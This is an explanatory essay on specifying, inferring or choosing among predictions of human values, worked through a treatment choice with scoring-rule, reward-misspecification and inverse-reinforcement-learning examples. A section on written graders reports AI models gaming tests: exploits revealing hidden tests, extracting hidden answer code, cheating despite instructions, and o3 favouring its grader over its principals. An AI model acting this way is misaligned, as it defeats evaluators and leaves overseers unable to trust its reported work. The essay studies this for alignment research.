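# Specifying a human utility function, inferring it, or letting people choose from predictions: what each requires and how each fails

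## The decision, the predictor and the ways human values can enter

A person who makes a decision with help from an expert or an AI system combines predictions of what each available action would lead to with judgments of how good or bad each result would be for whoever has to live with it. Advisers are often better at the predictions. A medical specialist, for example, has seen hundreds of cases of an illness that the patient has seen only once. But the patient is usually better placed to judge the results, because the specialist can't tell from medical knowledge how much this patient minds pain. The question is how to use the adviser's better predictions to serve the patient's values.

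Economists have treated this mainly as a question of how to pay experts. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy and wants to pay experts so that they reveal what they really think. AI safety researchers have come to the same question through proposals such as Oracle AI, which would restrict highly capable systems to making predictions and leave the pursuit of goals to people. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, asks how a person could safely act on such a system's predictions.

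The *decision maker*, often called the "principal" in papers, is the person or group whose values should determine the choice. The *predictor*, also called the "expert" or "agent", is the system or person that reports probabilities or advice in return for a score. A predictor's "belief" means only the probabilities it has arrived at, so using the word for a program implies nothing about the program's inner life.

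### A choice among three treatments

Suppose a patient has a painful but not dangerous illness, and her clinic offers three treatments. Treatment A brings a healthy recovery with probability 0.5, and treatment B does so with probability 0.25. With probability 0.9, treatment C cures the illness but takes away her speech. Otherwise, each treatment has no effect. She values a healthy recovery at 1, no recovery at 0, and a cure that takes away her speech at −0.5.

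| Treatment | Healthy recovery (value 1) | No recovery (value 0) | Cure with loss of speech (value −0.5) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.45 |

By cure rate alone, C is far ahead. By this patient's values it is worse than going home untreated, which is worth 0.

Each row of probabilities is an *outcome distribution*, which lists an action's possible outcomes and the probability of each. A *conditional prediction* is a predictor's report of such a row on the assumption that the decision maker takes that action. Chen and colleagues draw up the same kind of table for their energy company, with a 2/3 chance of profit from solar and 2/5 from wind. Only the row for the chosen action can be tested. If the company invests in wind, nobody finds out what solar would have returned.

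Treatment C resembles a real medical choice. *Speech and Survival* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1981) compared two treatments for one advanced stage of cancer of the larynx. Surgery left about 60 per cent of patients alive after three years but without normal speech, while radiation left 30 to 40 per cent alive with their voices more or less intact. From interviews with 37 healthy volunteers, 12 of them firefighters and 25 business managers, the paper calculated that roughly a fifth would choose radiation. The volunteers were imagining an illness they did not have, so the exact share deserves little weight, but some were willing to accept a much lower chance of survival to keep their speech, which a survival table leaves out.

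Clinicians do not reliably know which patients those are. In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, 20 per cent of patients were willing to give up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life, while 46 per cent of health care providers thought that their patients would be. The first percentage counts patients and the second counts providers, so the gap does not measure the size of the error, but it does suggest that providers overestimate patients' willingness. A clinic also cannot substitute the public's values for its patients'. Upton, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, surveyed 151 people who had been treated for the disease. Swallowing mattered most to them and voice came fifth out of seven concerns, whereas an earlier survey by the same group found that healthy people put voice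 second, after lifespan.

### What the numbers mean

The values 1, 0 and −0.5 make up a *utility function*: a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher average number. The average weights each outcome by its probability, and decision theorists call it *expected utility*. For an action *a* it is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the decision maker takes *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. For treatment C this gives 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.45.

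Most decision theorists today take utility as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, whereas the classical utilitarians took it as a measure of happiness. The preferences need not be selfish or limited to pleasure or health. For example, a patient may dread muteness because she sings to her children, and her utility function can include that preference.

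Choosing a treatment requires knowing how much the patient values each outcome, not just how she ranks them. Suppose a second patient would rather be cured and mute than stay ill, but would rather be healthy than either. If she values the mute cure at 0.4, treatment C is worth 0.36 and she should choose A. If she values it at 0.6, C is worth 0.54 and is better than A. Her ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With utilities of 10 for walking dry and unencumbered, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it at home has 4.4.

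The utilities have to get the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes right, but their zero point and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change the advice. If the first patient's values were 150, 50 and 0 instead of 1, 0 and −0.5, the treatments would score 100, 75 and 5, and A would still be best. The arbitrary unit becomes a problem when the decision maker is a group. If utility measures one person's preferences, it can't show whether a gap of 10 for Alice is bigger or smaller than a gap of 10 for Bob, so adding up their numbers takes a further judgement that the theory does not supply.

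One way for a clinic to get the −0.5 is the *standard gamble*. The interviewers in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on Tissue- and Implant-based Breast Reconstruction?* asked each participant to choose between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble between her best and worst outcomes. They started with the best outcome guaranteed and lowered its probability step by step until she preferred the certain outcome. For the patient in the clinic, the middling outcome is to stay ill. She would switch when the gamble offered a 1/3 chance of healthy recovery and a 2/3 chance of the cure that leaves her mute, because 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0, the utility of staying ill. Her −0.5 is shorthand for that choice. It means that, for her, the step down from illness to muteness is half as large as the step up from illness to health.

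Expected utility theory is the main account of how to choose well under uncertainty. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) lists four standing challenges to it: infinite value, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

### Paying a predictor to be honest

The probabilities in the table have to come from somewhere too, and a predictor needs a reason to report the ones it believes. A *scoring rule* provides the reason. It is a formula that pays a predictor according to its report and what then happened. Write S(*p*, *o*) for the payment when the predictor reported the distribution *p* and outcome *o* occurred. If the predictor's true belief is *q*, the payment it should expect from reporting *p* is

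S(*p*, *q*) = Σ *q*(*o*) · S(*p*, *o*).

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. Strictness matters because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a flat payment of $5 for any forecast is proper. The expert gains nothing by lying under such a payment, but also has no incentive to think about the forecast.

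Paying a predictor the probability it assigned to what actually happened can reward dishonest reports. Under this rule, the clinic pays 0.8 if the predictor said 0.8 and the event occurred. Suppose the predictor correctly believes that treatment B brings recovery with probability 0.25, and the patient will take B whatever the predictor says. The predictor earns 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625 on average if it reports honestly, but 0.75 if it reports 0, meaning that B never works. Gneiting and Raftery call this formula the linear score and note that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal, because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating the probability of whatever they think most likely.

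The *log score* fixes this by using the logarithm of that probability as the score: S(*p*, *o*) = ln *p*(*o*). The two rules compare as follows for the same belief about treatment B.

| Reported chance that B brings recovery | Expected linear score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | −∞ |
| 0.10 | 0.700 | −0.655 |
| 0.25 (the true belief) | 0.625 | −0.562 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | −0.693 |

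Log scores are never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. The honest entry, 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562, is the best in its column and would still be the best if the table included every possible report. For a belief *q* and a report *p*, the expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), whose slope with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The slope is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and negative when *p* is above *q*, so any report other than *q* lowers the expected score. The rule's one awkward feature is the entry of −∞. If a predictor declares an event impossible and the event happens, its score is −∞, and Chen and colleagues leave the log score out of their formal definition for that reason.

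The idea is an old one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier, writing in 1950, as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Brier's rule penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the event. The log score goes back to I. J. Good in 1952. Both are in daily use: the forecasting platform Metaculus evaluates its contributors with the log score, and Good Judgment Open uses Brier's. (Papers disagree about the sign. Waghmare and Ziegel treat a score as a penalty to make small, Gneiting and Raftery as a reward to make large, and the numbers above follow the second habit.)

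The log score can be used to train predictive models as well as to pay forecasters. Statisticians commonly fit a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the settings under which the observed data would have been most probable. Waghmare and Ziegel show that this amounts to optimising the model's log score on the data. A predictive model trained this way is therefore already optimised for the payment in the right-hand column.

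However, the log score does not depend on how good or bad the outcome is. A correct forecast of muteness gets the same score as an equally confident and correct forecast of health. A clinic with a perfectly honest predictor would have the probabilities in the first table but not the patient's utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5.

### Four routes for values

The patient, or someone acting for her, can write her values down beforehand as a utility function. The system then computes the expected utility of each treatment and chooses the treatment with the highest. In the clinic the function needs only three numbers, but most real decisions have far too many outcomes to list. Hudson counts stating preferences over all of them among the famously hard parts of aligning AI with human wishes.

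A system can also infer her values from what she, or people like her, choose. In the survey by Upton and colleagues, for example, each patient made 15 choices between imaginary treatments that differed in seven features, including cure rate, lifespan, voice and swallowing. The researchers estimated from those choices how much utility each patient attached to each level of each feature, so patients did not have to supply the numbers themselves. They calculated a feature's importance as the gap in utility between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of those gaps across all seven features. Swallowing came out at 25.7 per cent, lifespan at 21.5, the chance of cure at 14.0 and voice at 9.2. A related method trains a model to predict which results people will approve of, then uses its predictions as the goal for another system. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way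 of training language models, works like this.

A third possibility is for the patient's values to enter after the treatment, when she rates the one outcome that occurred. The predictor recommends a treatment, she follows it, and she pays the predictor according to how good the result was. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* begins with a similar case, in which a firm hires a better-informed consultant for a major strategic decision. The simplest scheme they consider gives the consultant a fixed share of the firm at the outset, so the consultant gains when the firm does.

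Alternatively, the predictor can report only the outcome distribution for each treatment, and the patient picks the one she likes best from the three rows. The clinic pays the predictor for accuracy alone. The patient doesn't need utility numbers, only a preference between any two rows. In Hudson's formal version, her preferences must cover every pair of distributions and must not be circular.

In 2023 Rubi Hudson argued that people don't have to specify their values if they can choose among reported distributions. Caspar Oesterheld replied that rating one outcome after it happens can be easier than comparing whole distributions beforehand.

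## A written utility function that an agent maximises

Suppose the clinic lets an agent, a system that acts on its own calculations, choose the treatment, and writes a utility function for it to maximise. The staff assume that patients want to be cured, so the function gives 1 to any cure and 0 to everything else. Treatment C scores 0.9, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25, so the agent picks C, which this patient likes least. The agent's probabilities and arithmetic are correct, but the function leaves out speech.

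To repair the utility function, the clinic has to add speech and decide how much it counts relative to a cure. For this patient, losing her speech lowers the value of a cure from 1 to −0.5, a drop of 1.5. The clinic also needs a way to measure speech. If it counts anyone who can make a sound as able to speak, a treatment that leaves her able only to croak will lose no points.

A rough exchange rate is sometimes enough. If the clinic sets a penalty *w* for lost speech, C's score becomes 0.9 × (1 − *w*), and the scores for A and B don't change.

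| Penalty *w* | Score of C | Choice among A, B and C | Choice if A is unavailable | Choice between C and no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | C | C | C |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | A | C | C |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | A | B | C |
| 1.5 (correct) | −0.45 | A | B | No treatment |

If the penalty is set to 0.5, a third of what it should be, the agent chooses correctly while A is in stock. When the clinic runs out of A, the agent wrongly switches to C, an error no one could have predicted from its earlier choices.

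Designers of AI agents usually write a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or step, and the agent tries to maximise the total. The same kinds of error occur in reward functions. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports experiments with nine faulty reward functions in four simulated environments. Some had the wrong weights, some used a different measure for the same concept, and some applied the measure to only part of the domain. Agents trained on five of the nine did badly by the true reward. In four cases the behaviour changed abruptly as the model grew more capable, so tests on a weaker model could have missed the problem.

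One big advantage of a written function is that people can read it. When the agent recommends C, anyone at the clinic can open the function and see that speech isn't in it. The patient can object to the −0.5. Nobody has to guess her values from her behaviour. In a narrow enough domain, the function can even be complete. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where a player who cares only about winning needs a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for all others.

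### What happens to the features left out

An agent can destroy a feature left out of its utility function, such as speech, even though it has no direct reason to, because features often compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which the human wants more of, and a resource limit that prevents them all from rising together. The human gives a robot a function that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises it. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the function includes.

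Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designer writes down only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The figures below follow from those formulas if the system starts with high diversity and well-being and no attribute can fall below zero.

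| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Written function | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the written function and true utility rise together, so a designer who saw only this stretch would be satisfied. But from the third row to the fourth, the written score rises by 0.14 while true utility falls by nearly 2.

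Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can be unlimited. Optimising any incomplete function will eventually push the human's utility below any given level if moving the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are impossible or undesirable, and if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are roughly enough to meet the first condition. But the theorem also assumes an agent that optimises one fixed function to the limit. The clinic's agent has only three actions, the worst of which is worth −0.45. An agent that could design new treatments would come closer to the theorem, because it could keep giving up whatever the function omits for slightly higher cure rates.

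One remedy is to forbid the agent to change anything that the function omits. The written score can then rise only when true utility does, but the agent has to know what the omitted features are, and a designer who could list them would need the rule less. Another remedy is to keep rewriting the function. If the agent wastes nothing, and the function always covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, then small steps make the human better off. In the table, the human should let the system run to the second row, where all four attributes matter equally, and then switch it off. She must therefore be able to judge the level of well-being, which she left out of the function because it was hard to measure.

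A function can also include too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when people reward a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. For example, a clinic might pay for tests because tests lead to cures. In the paper's example, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone, worth −1 per step, and then a goal with a large reward, before returning to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to reach the stepping stone succeeds with probability 1/100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

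Now suppose the designer, knowing that the stepping stone leads to the goal, writes +1 for it instead of −1. Under the written function, a full round averages about 0.21 per step, while staying on the stepping stone gives 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently, and the human gets −1 per step, the worst average possible in the example. The mistake of 2 points was small next to the reward of 20, and it favoured a useful state. Not every such mistake does this much harm. The example needs a goal that the agent can reach only rarely and a stepping stone where it can stay indefinitely.

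### Contracts and the number of values

Economists and lawyers have long known that people can't write down everything they want from someone who works for them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. If a buyer simply promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, the contract doesn't cover what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee every case, because drafting is expensive, or because no court could verify the condition. Sometimes they leave them on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. The paper argues that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" for the same reasons.

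Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A farmer knows that rotten peas don't count, and a court would agree. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that AI systems should use law and custom in this way too. Today's language models can predict that a buyer of peas wants fresh ones, but that prediction doesn't affect what an agent does if it simply maximises a written score, unless the score depends on freshness. The comparison with contracts explains why gaps are normal, but it doesn't show how much harm a particular gap will do.

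Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people would have to communicate to close the gaps. In the paper's model, *N* parties, some human and some AI, have to agree on *M* objectives. Each objective gives a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The parties exchange messages until any two of them very probably expect nearly the same value on every objective, within a tolerance ε. In the worst case, the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to

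*M* · *N*² · log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, doubling the number of parties quadruples it, and tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles it. The bound is no obstacle for one patient, one agent and ten objectives, but it becomes one if people need a separate objective for every state of the world, since a world described by 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list of values.

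The bound holds even for perfectly rational parties with unlimited computing power. But it is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some objectives are this hard to agree on, and human values may be much more regular than those. It also counts all bits equally, regardless of how much effort it takes to supply them. A model trained on a large share of what people have written has already received many bits about human values, with little effort from the person now giving it instructions.

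Nayebi's other main result concerns rare states. Parties with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs from samples, and they need very many samples to find a difference that shows up only in rare cases. If a function goes wrong in one case in a million, a thousand random checks will miss the fault 99.9 per cent of the time, and an even chance of catching it takes about 693,000 checks. Nayebi constructs cases in which the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states, and infers that *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend, is "globally inevitable". This inference goes beyond the proof, which shows that checkers with limited samples will leave some faults unfound. Reward hacking also requires an agent that finds a fault and gains by using it. Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate checks on the states where a mistake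 would do the most harm, is sensible either way.

### Models that exploit written graders

Coding tests show how often current models find such faults. A test suite is a simple written function that gives a program credit only if it passes. It stands in for what the programmer wants, which is working code.

In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, and estimated the length of task that it completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal the hidden tests,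 and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The test suite was meant to measure ability, but the estimate depended mostly on how the evaluators classified cheating, which the suite could not distinguish from success.

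Asking a model not to cheat doesn't reliably help. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) tested several wordings of a task's instructions on OpenAI's older o3 model, and Rogero reproduces the results. The model hacked the reward in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, and in the same share when the prompt added "Please do not cheat". The rate was 70 per cent when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer likely intended.

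Other tests found much less exploitation. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, checked all 2,912 trials of fourteen models and found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38, or 1.3 per cent. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader worked from its own clean copy of the code. Eight attempts earned some reward by exploiting the task itself, but setting those scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. The rate of exploits also varies by model. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), it ranged from 0 per cent for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

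These rates come from different tasks and definitions of cheating, so they can't be averaged into one rate at which models exploit graders. They do suggest that good engineering can prevent a lot of tampering. That engineering would not have helped the clinic, though, because C scored 0.9 without any tampering.

### Whether human values fit a utility function

So far we have assumed that the patient has a correct utility function and that the clinic failed to write it down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether people have one. In its example, someone must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have a gap in her preferences, meaning that she prefers neither option but doesn't consider them equally good. One sign of such a gap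 is that a small bonus, such as a slightly better flat in the new country, wouldn't settle her choice, although it would if the options were exactly tied. A utility function can't represent this gap because it gives each option a single number, so one option must be higher or the two must be equal. The paper cites experiments in which people's preferences have such gaps.

Reward functions also can't easily express a wish to keep a promise unless each state records what the agent promised, because they add up rewards for separate states and actions. Utility functions over whole histories can express such a wish, but there are so many of them that people have trouble finding or computing the right one.

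The classic defence of utility functions is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, some utility function represents them. But one of the axioms is that she can compare any two options, which is the point in dispute. A better defence is that a utility function can be useful without being exact. It is short and covers new cases, whereas a list of every comparison she would make would be enormous and give no guidance on choices that weren't in it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and suggest versions that allow for gaps in a person's preferences, such as using a range of numbers instead of a single number.

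A range works well in the clinic. Suppose another patient values a healthy recovery at 1 and no recovery at 0, but can only place the mute cure somewhere between −0.5 and 0.2. Treatment C is then worth between −0.45 and 0.18, and A, at 0.5, is better across that whole range. If her range for the mute cure runs from −0.5 to 0.7, C is worth between −0.45 and 0.63, and the function can't settle the choice, so the clinic should ask her. Using a range therefore answers the objection for systems that can hand a hard choice back to a person, but not for an agent that has to act alone. Someone must pick a number before that agent can act, and the patient doesn't have one. Choosing among reported distributions doesn't fully escape the objection either, since Hudson's formal version of that approach also rules out such gaps in a person's preferences.

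### If the function were correct

In the 2023 exchange with Oesterheld, Hudson remarked that if people could properly specify the utility function they wanted, they could skip the predictors and train an AI to maximise it, though they would still have to get the AI to adopt that goal. This is a persuasive argument against requiring a full utility function to use predictors. But the agent would still have to make predictions internally, where the clinic may be unable to see or score them. If it had the right values but mistakenly believed that B cures 60 per cent of patients, it would choose B over A.

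The exception in Hudson's remark is also large. A simple program that multiplies probabilities by utilities has the function in its code, but a trained model doesn't. Training only reinforces behaviour that scored well, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Researchers call the problem of getting the intended goal into the model *inner alignment*. Rogero describes an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned versions of o3 to believe that its grader would reward one thing and the people it worked for wanted another. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this preference grew over the course of its original training. A designer who wrote the correct function could still end up with a model that pursues whatever it expects the grader to reward.

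However, many decisions don't need a correct function. Among the clinic's three treatments, any penalty for lost speech above about 0.44 leads to A. A clinic could apply such a rough function to the probabilities that an honest predictor reports, show the patient the result and let her overrule it. This is much safer with three familiar treatments than with thousands of new ones, because the more options an agent can search, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one ranks first because of an error in the function.

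## Inferring a utility function from human behaviour

The clinic's doctors choose treatments every day. If they know their patients and try to act in their interests, a system could infer a utility function from the treatment records. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

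Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was the best possible. Even under that assumption, many reward functions fit the behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a function that gives 0 to everything always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

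Real doctors don't always make the best choice, and two of them may treat the same patient differently. Most later methods assume that people choose better options more often, but not every time. In the usual formula, the odds of choosing A over B are

P(A) / P(B) = exp(*k* · [EU(A) − EU(B)]).

The number *k* measures how closely choices follow values. The doctors choose at random if *k* is 0, nearly always take the better option if *k* is large, and tend to take the worse one if *k* is negative. Computer scientists call the formula *Boltzmann rationality* or *softmax*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists arrived at the same formula independently.

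Suppose the clinic has records of many patients who share the first patient's values. Their doctors chose A for 71.9 per cent of them, B for 26.5 per cent and C for 1.6 per cent. The system has the recovery rates, and it sets healthy recovery at 1 and no recovery at 0. The odds of A over B are about 2.7, whose natural logarithm is 1. Since A is worth 0.25 more than B, *k* must be 4. The odds of B over C are about 16.6, whose logarithm is 2.8, so C is worth 2.8/4 = 0.7 less than B, which makes its value −0.45. Treatment C brings the mute cure with probability 0.9, so the system can calculate, without asking the patient, that the mute cure is worth −0.5 to her.

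When there are more features and more data, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Google Maps is the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. Its developers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. It probably helps that travellers know roughly where the roads lead, and that the system applies what it learned to the same roads.

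### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless because the unit of utility is arbitrary. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, points out that a change in the scale of the rewards can cancel out a change in the noise. For example, doubling every value and halving *k* leaves every choice unchanged.

Sequential decisions create a worse ambiguity. Suppose a patient needs a referral before she can receive a treatment that is certain to work. One reward function gives 1 for her recovery and 0 for everything else. Another gives 1 for the referral, 0 for treating her once she is referred, and −1 for sending her home untreated after the referral. Under both functions, referral followed by treatment totals 1 and every other course totals 0, so they predict the same behaviour. But if the hospital starts losing referrals,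 a lost referral scores 0 under the first function and still scores 1 under the second. An agent that had learned the second function would keep writing referrals that don't result in treatment.

Rawat and Rust give the general form of this ambiguity. They also report that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. This helps little if the agent itself will change the environment in ways nobody has observed, an objection that *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises against the whole approach.

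### Values, mistakes and beliefs

Now suppose that C is not on offer, and that doctors chose B in 73 per cent of the recorded cases and A in 27 per cent. The logarithm of the odds of A over B is −1. At least three explanations of the doctors' choices fit this figure perfectly.

| Account of the doctors | Believed recovery rate, A | Believed recovery rate, B | Value of recovery | *k* | Predicted share for B |
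|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They want recovery and know the rates, but tend to pick the worse option | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −4 | 73% |
| They know the rates and choose sensibly, but want patients to stay ill | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 4 | 73% |
| They want recovery and choose sensibly, but have the rates the wrong way round | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 73% |

An agent that trusts the true recovery rates would prescribe A if it accepted either account in which the doctors want patients to recover. If it concluded that the doctors want patients to stay ill, it would prefer to give no treatment. More records of the same kind wouldn't show which account is right, because all three predict the same share however many patients there are.

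The clinic could test for mistaken beliefs by showing the doctors the trial results. If the doctors believed the results and switched to A, the clinic would have good reason to think they had been misinformed. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer their preferences, but sometimes they assume the preferences and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game and inferred what the servers believed about where to aim.

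No experiment of this kind can distinguish perverse doctors from incompetent ones, because reversing both the doctors' values and the sign of *k* leaves their predicted behaviour the same in every situation.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway.

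Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and show that this preference fails here. Two of the simplest accounts of the doctors would be:

- The doctors want nothing, and follow a fixed list of prescriptions.
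- The doctors want only to prescribe exactly what they do prescribe, and they are perfect at it.

Both accounts are useless to an agent that wants to help, but they are also short. In any account of the doctors, however sensible, running the planner on the reward function produces the doctors' behaviour, so a program for that behaviour need be only slightly longer than the account. A few more lines turn the program into either of the useless accounts. This is true even starting from the shortest account, so the useless ones are at most slightly longer than that.

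Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account is much longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include the strength of the effect for each good. This claim about length is a conjecture with qualitative support, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible account were among the shortest, an account with the opposite values would be about as short, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a couple of minus signs.

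Choosing between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. In the clinic, three natural ones are that recovery is good, that doctors know the recovery rates, and that they choose the better option more often than not. If the model has left nothing out, the records show that at least one of these is false, but not which one. The model may well have left something out, though. If A was often out of stock and the records don't mention it, the system will mistake the shortage for a dislike of A.

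Looking at how a person reaches a decision can also help. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely holding can beat, and she calls his bet. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but they would still need to know what the parts of that procedure stood for.

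People constantly attribute wishes and mistakes to each other and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. A language model can presumably learn many of these assumptions from what people write. The theorem is therefore less alarming in practice than it sounds, because nobody has to build a system that assumes only simplicity. But the inferred values then depend on the writers' assumptions as well as on the doctors' choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

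### When the model of choice is wrong

Any usable assumption about how people choose will be partly false. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how wrong such an assumption can be before the inference fails. They suppose unlimited data and test the inferred reward function against two standards. Under the weaker standard, the same behaviour must be best according to both the inferred and the true reward functions. Under the stricter one, both functions must rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

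A system that assumes perfect choices, as Ng and Russell did, has no guarantee under either standard if that assumption is at all wrong. The noisy-choice formula correctly identifies the best behaviour whenever people take the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. If doctors choose A for 60 per cent of patients, B for 30 and C for 10, the system will correctly learn that A is best even if the true odds don't follow the exponential formula. It may still get the value of the mute cure wrong, because the full ranking is guaranteed to be right only if the error is confined to *k*. The doctors who choose B in 73 per cent of cases don't meet even the weaker condition, that the best action is the most common, unless B really is better.

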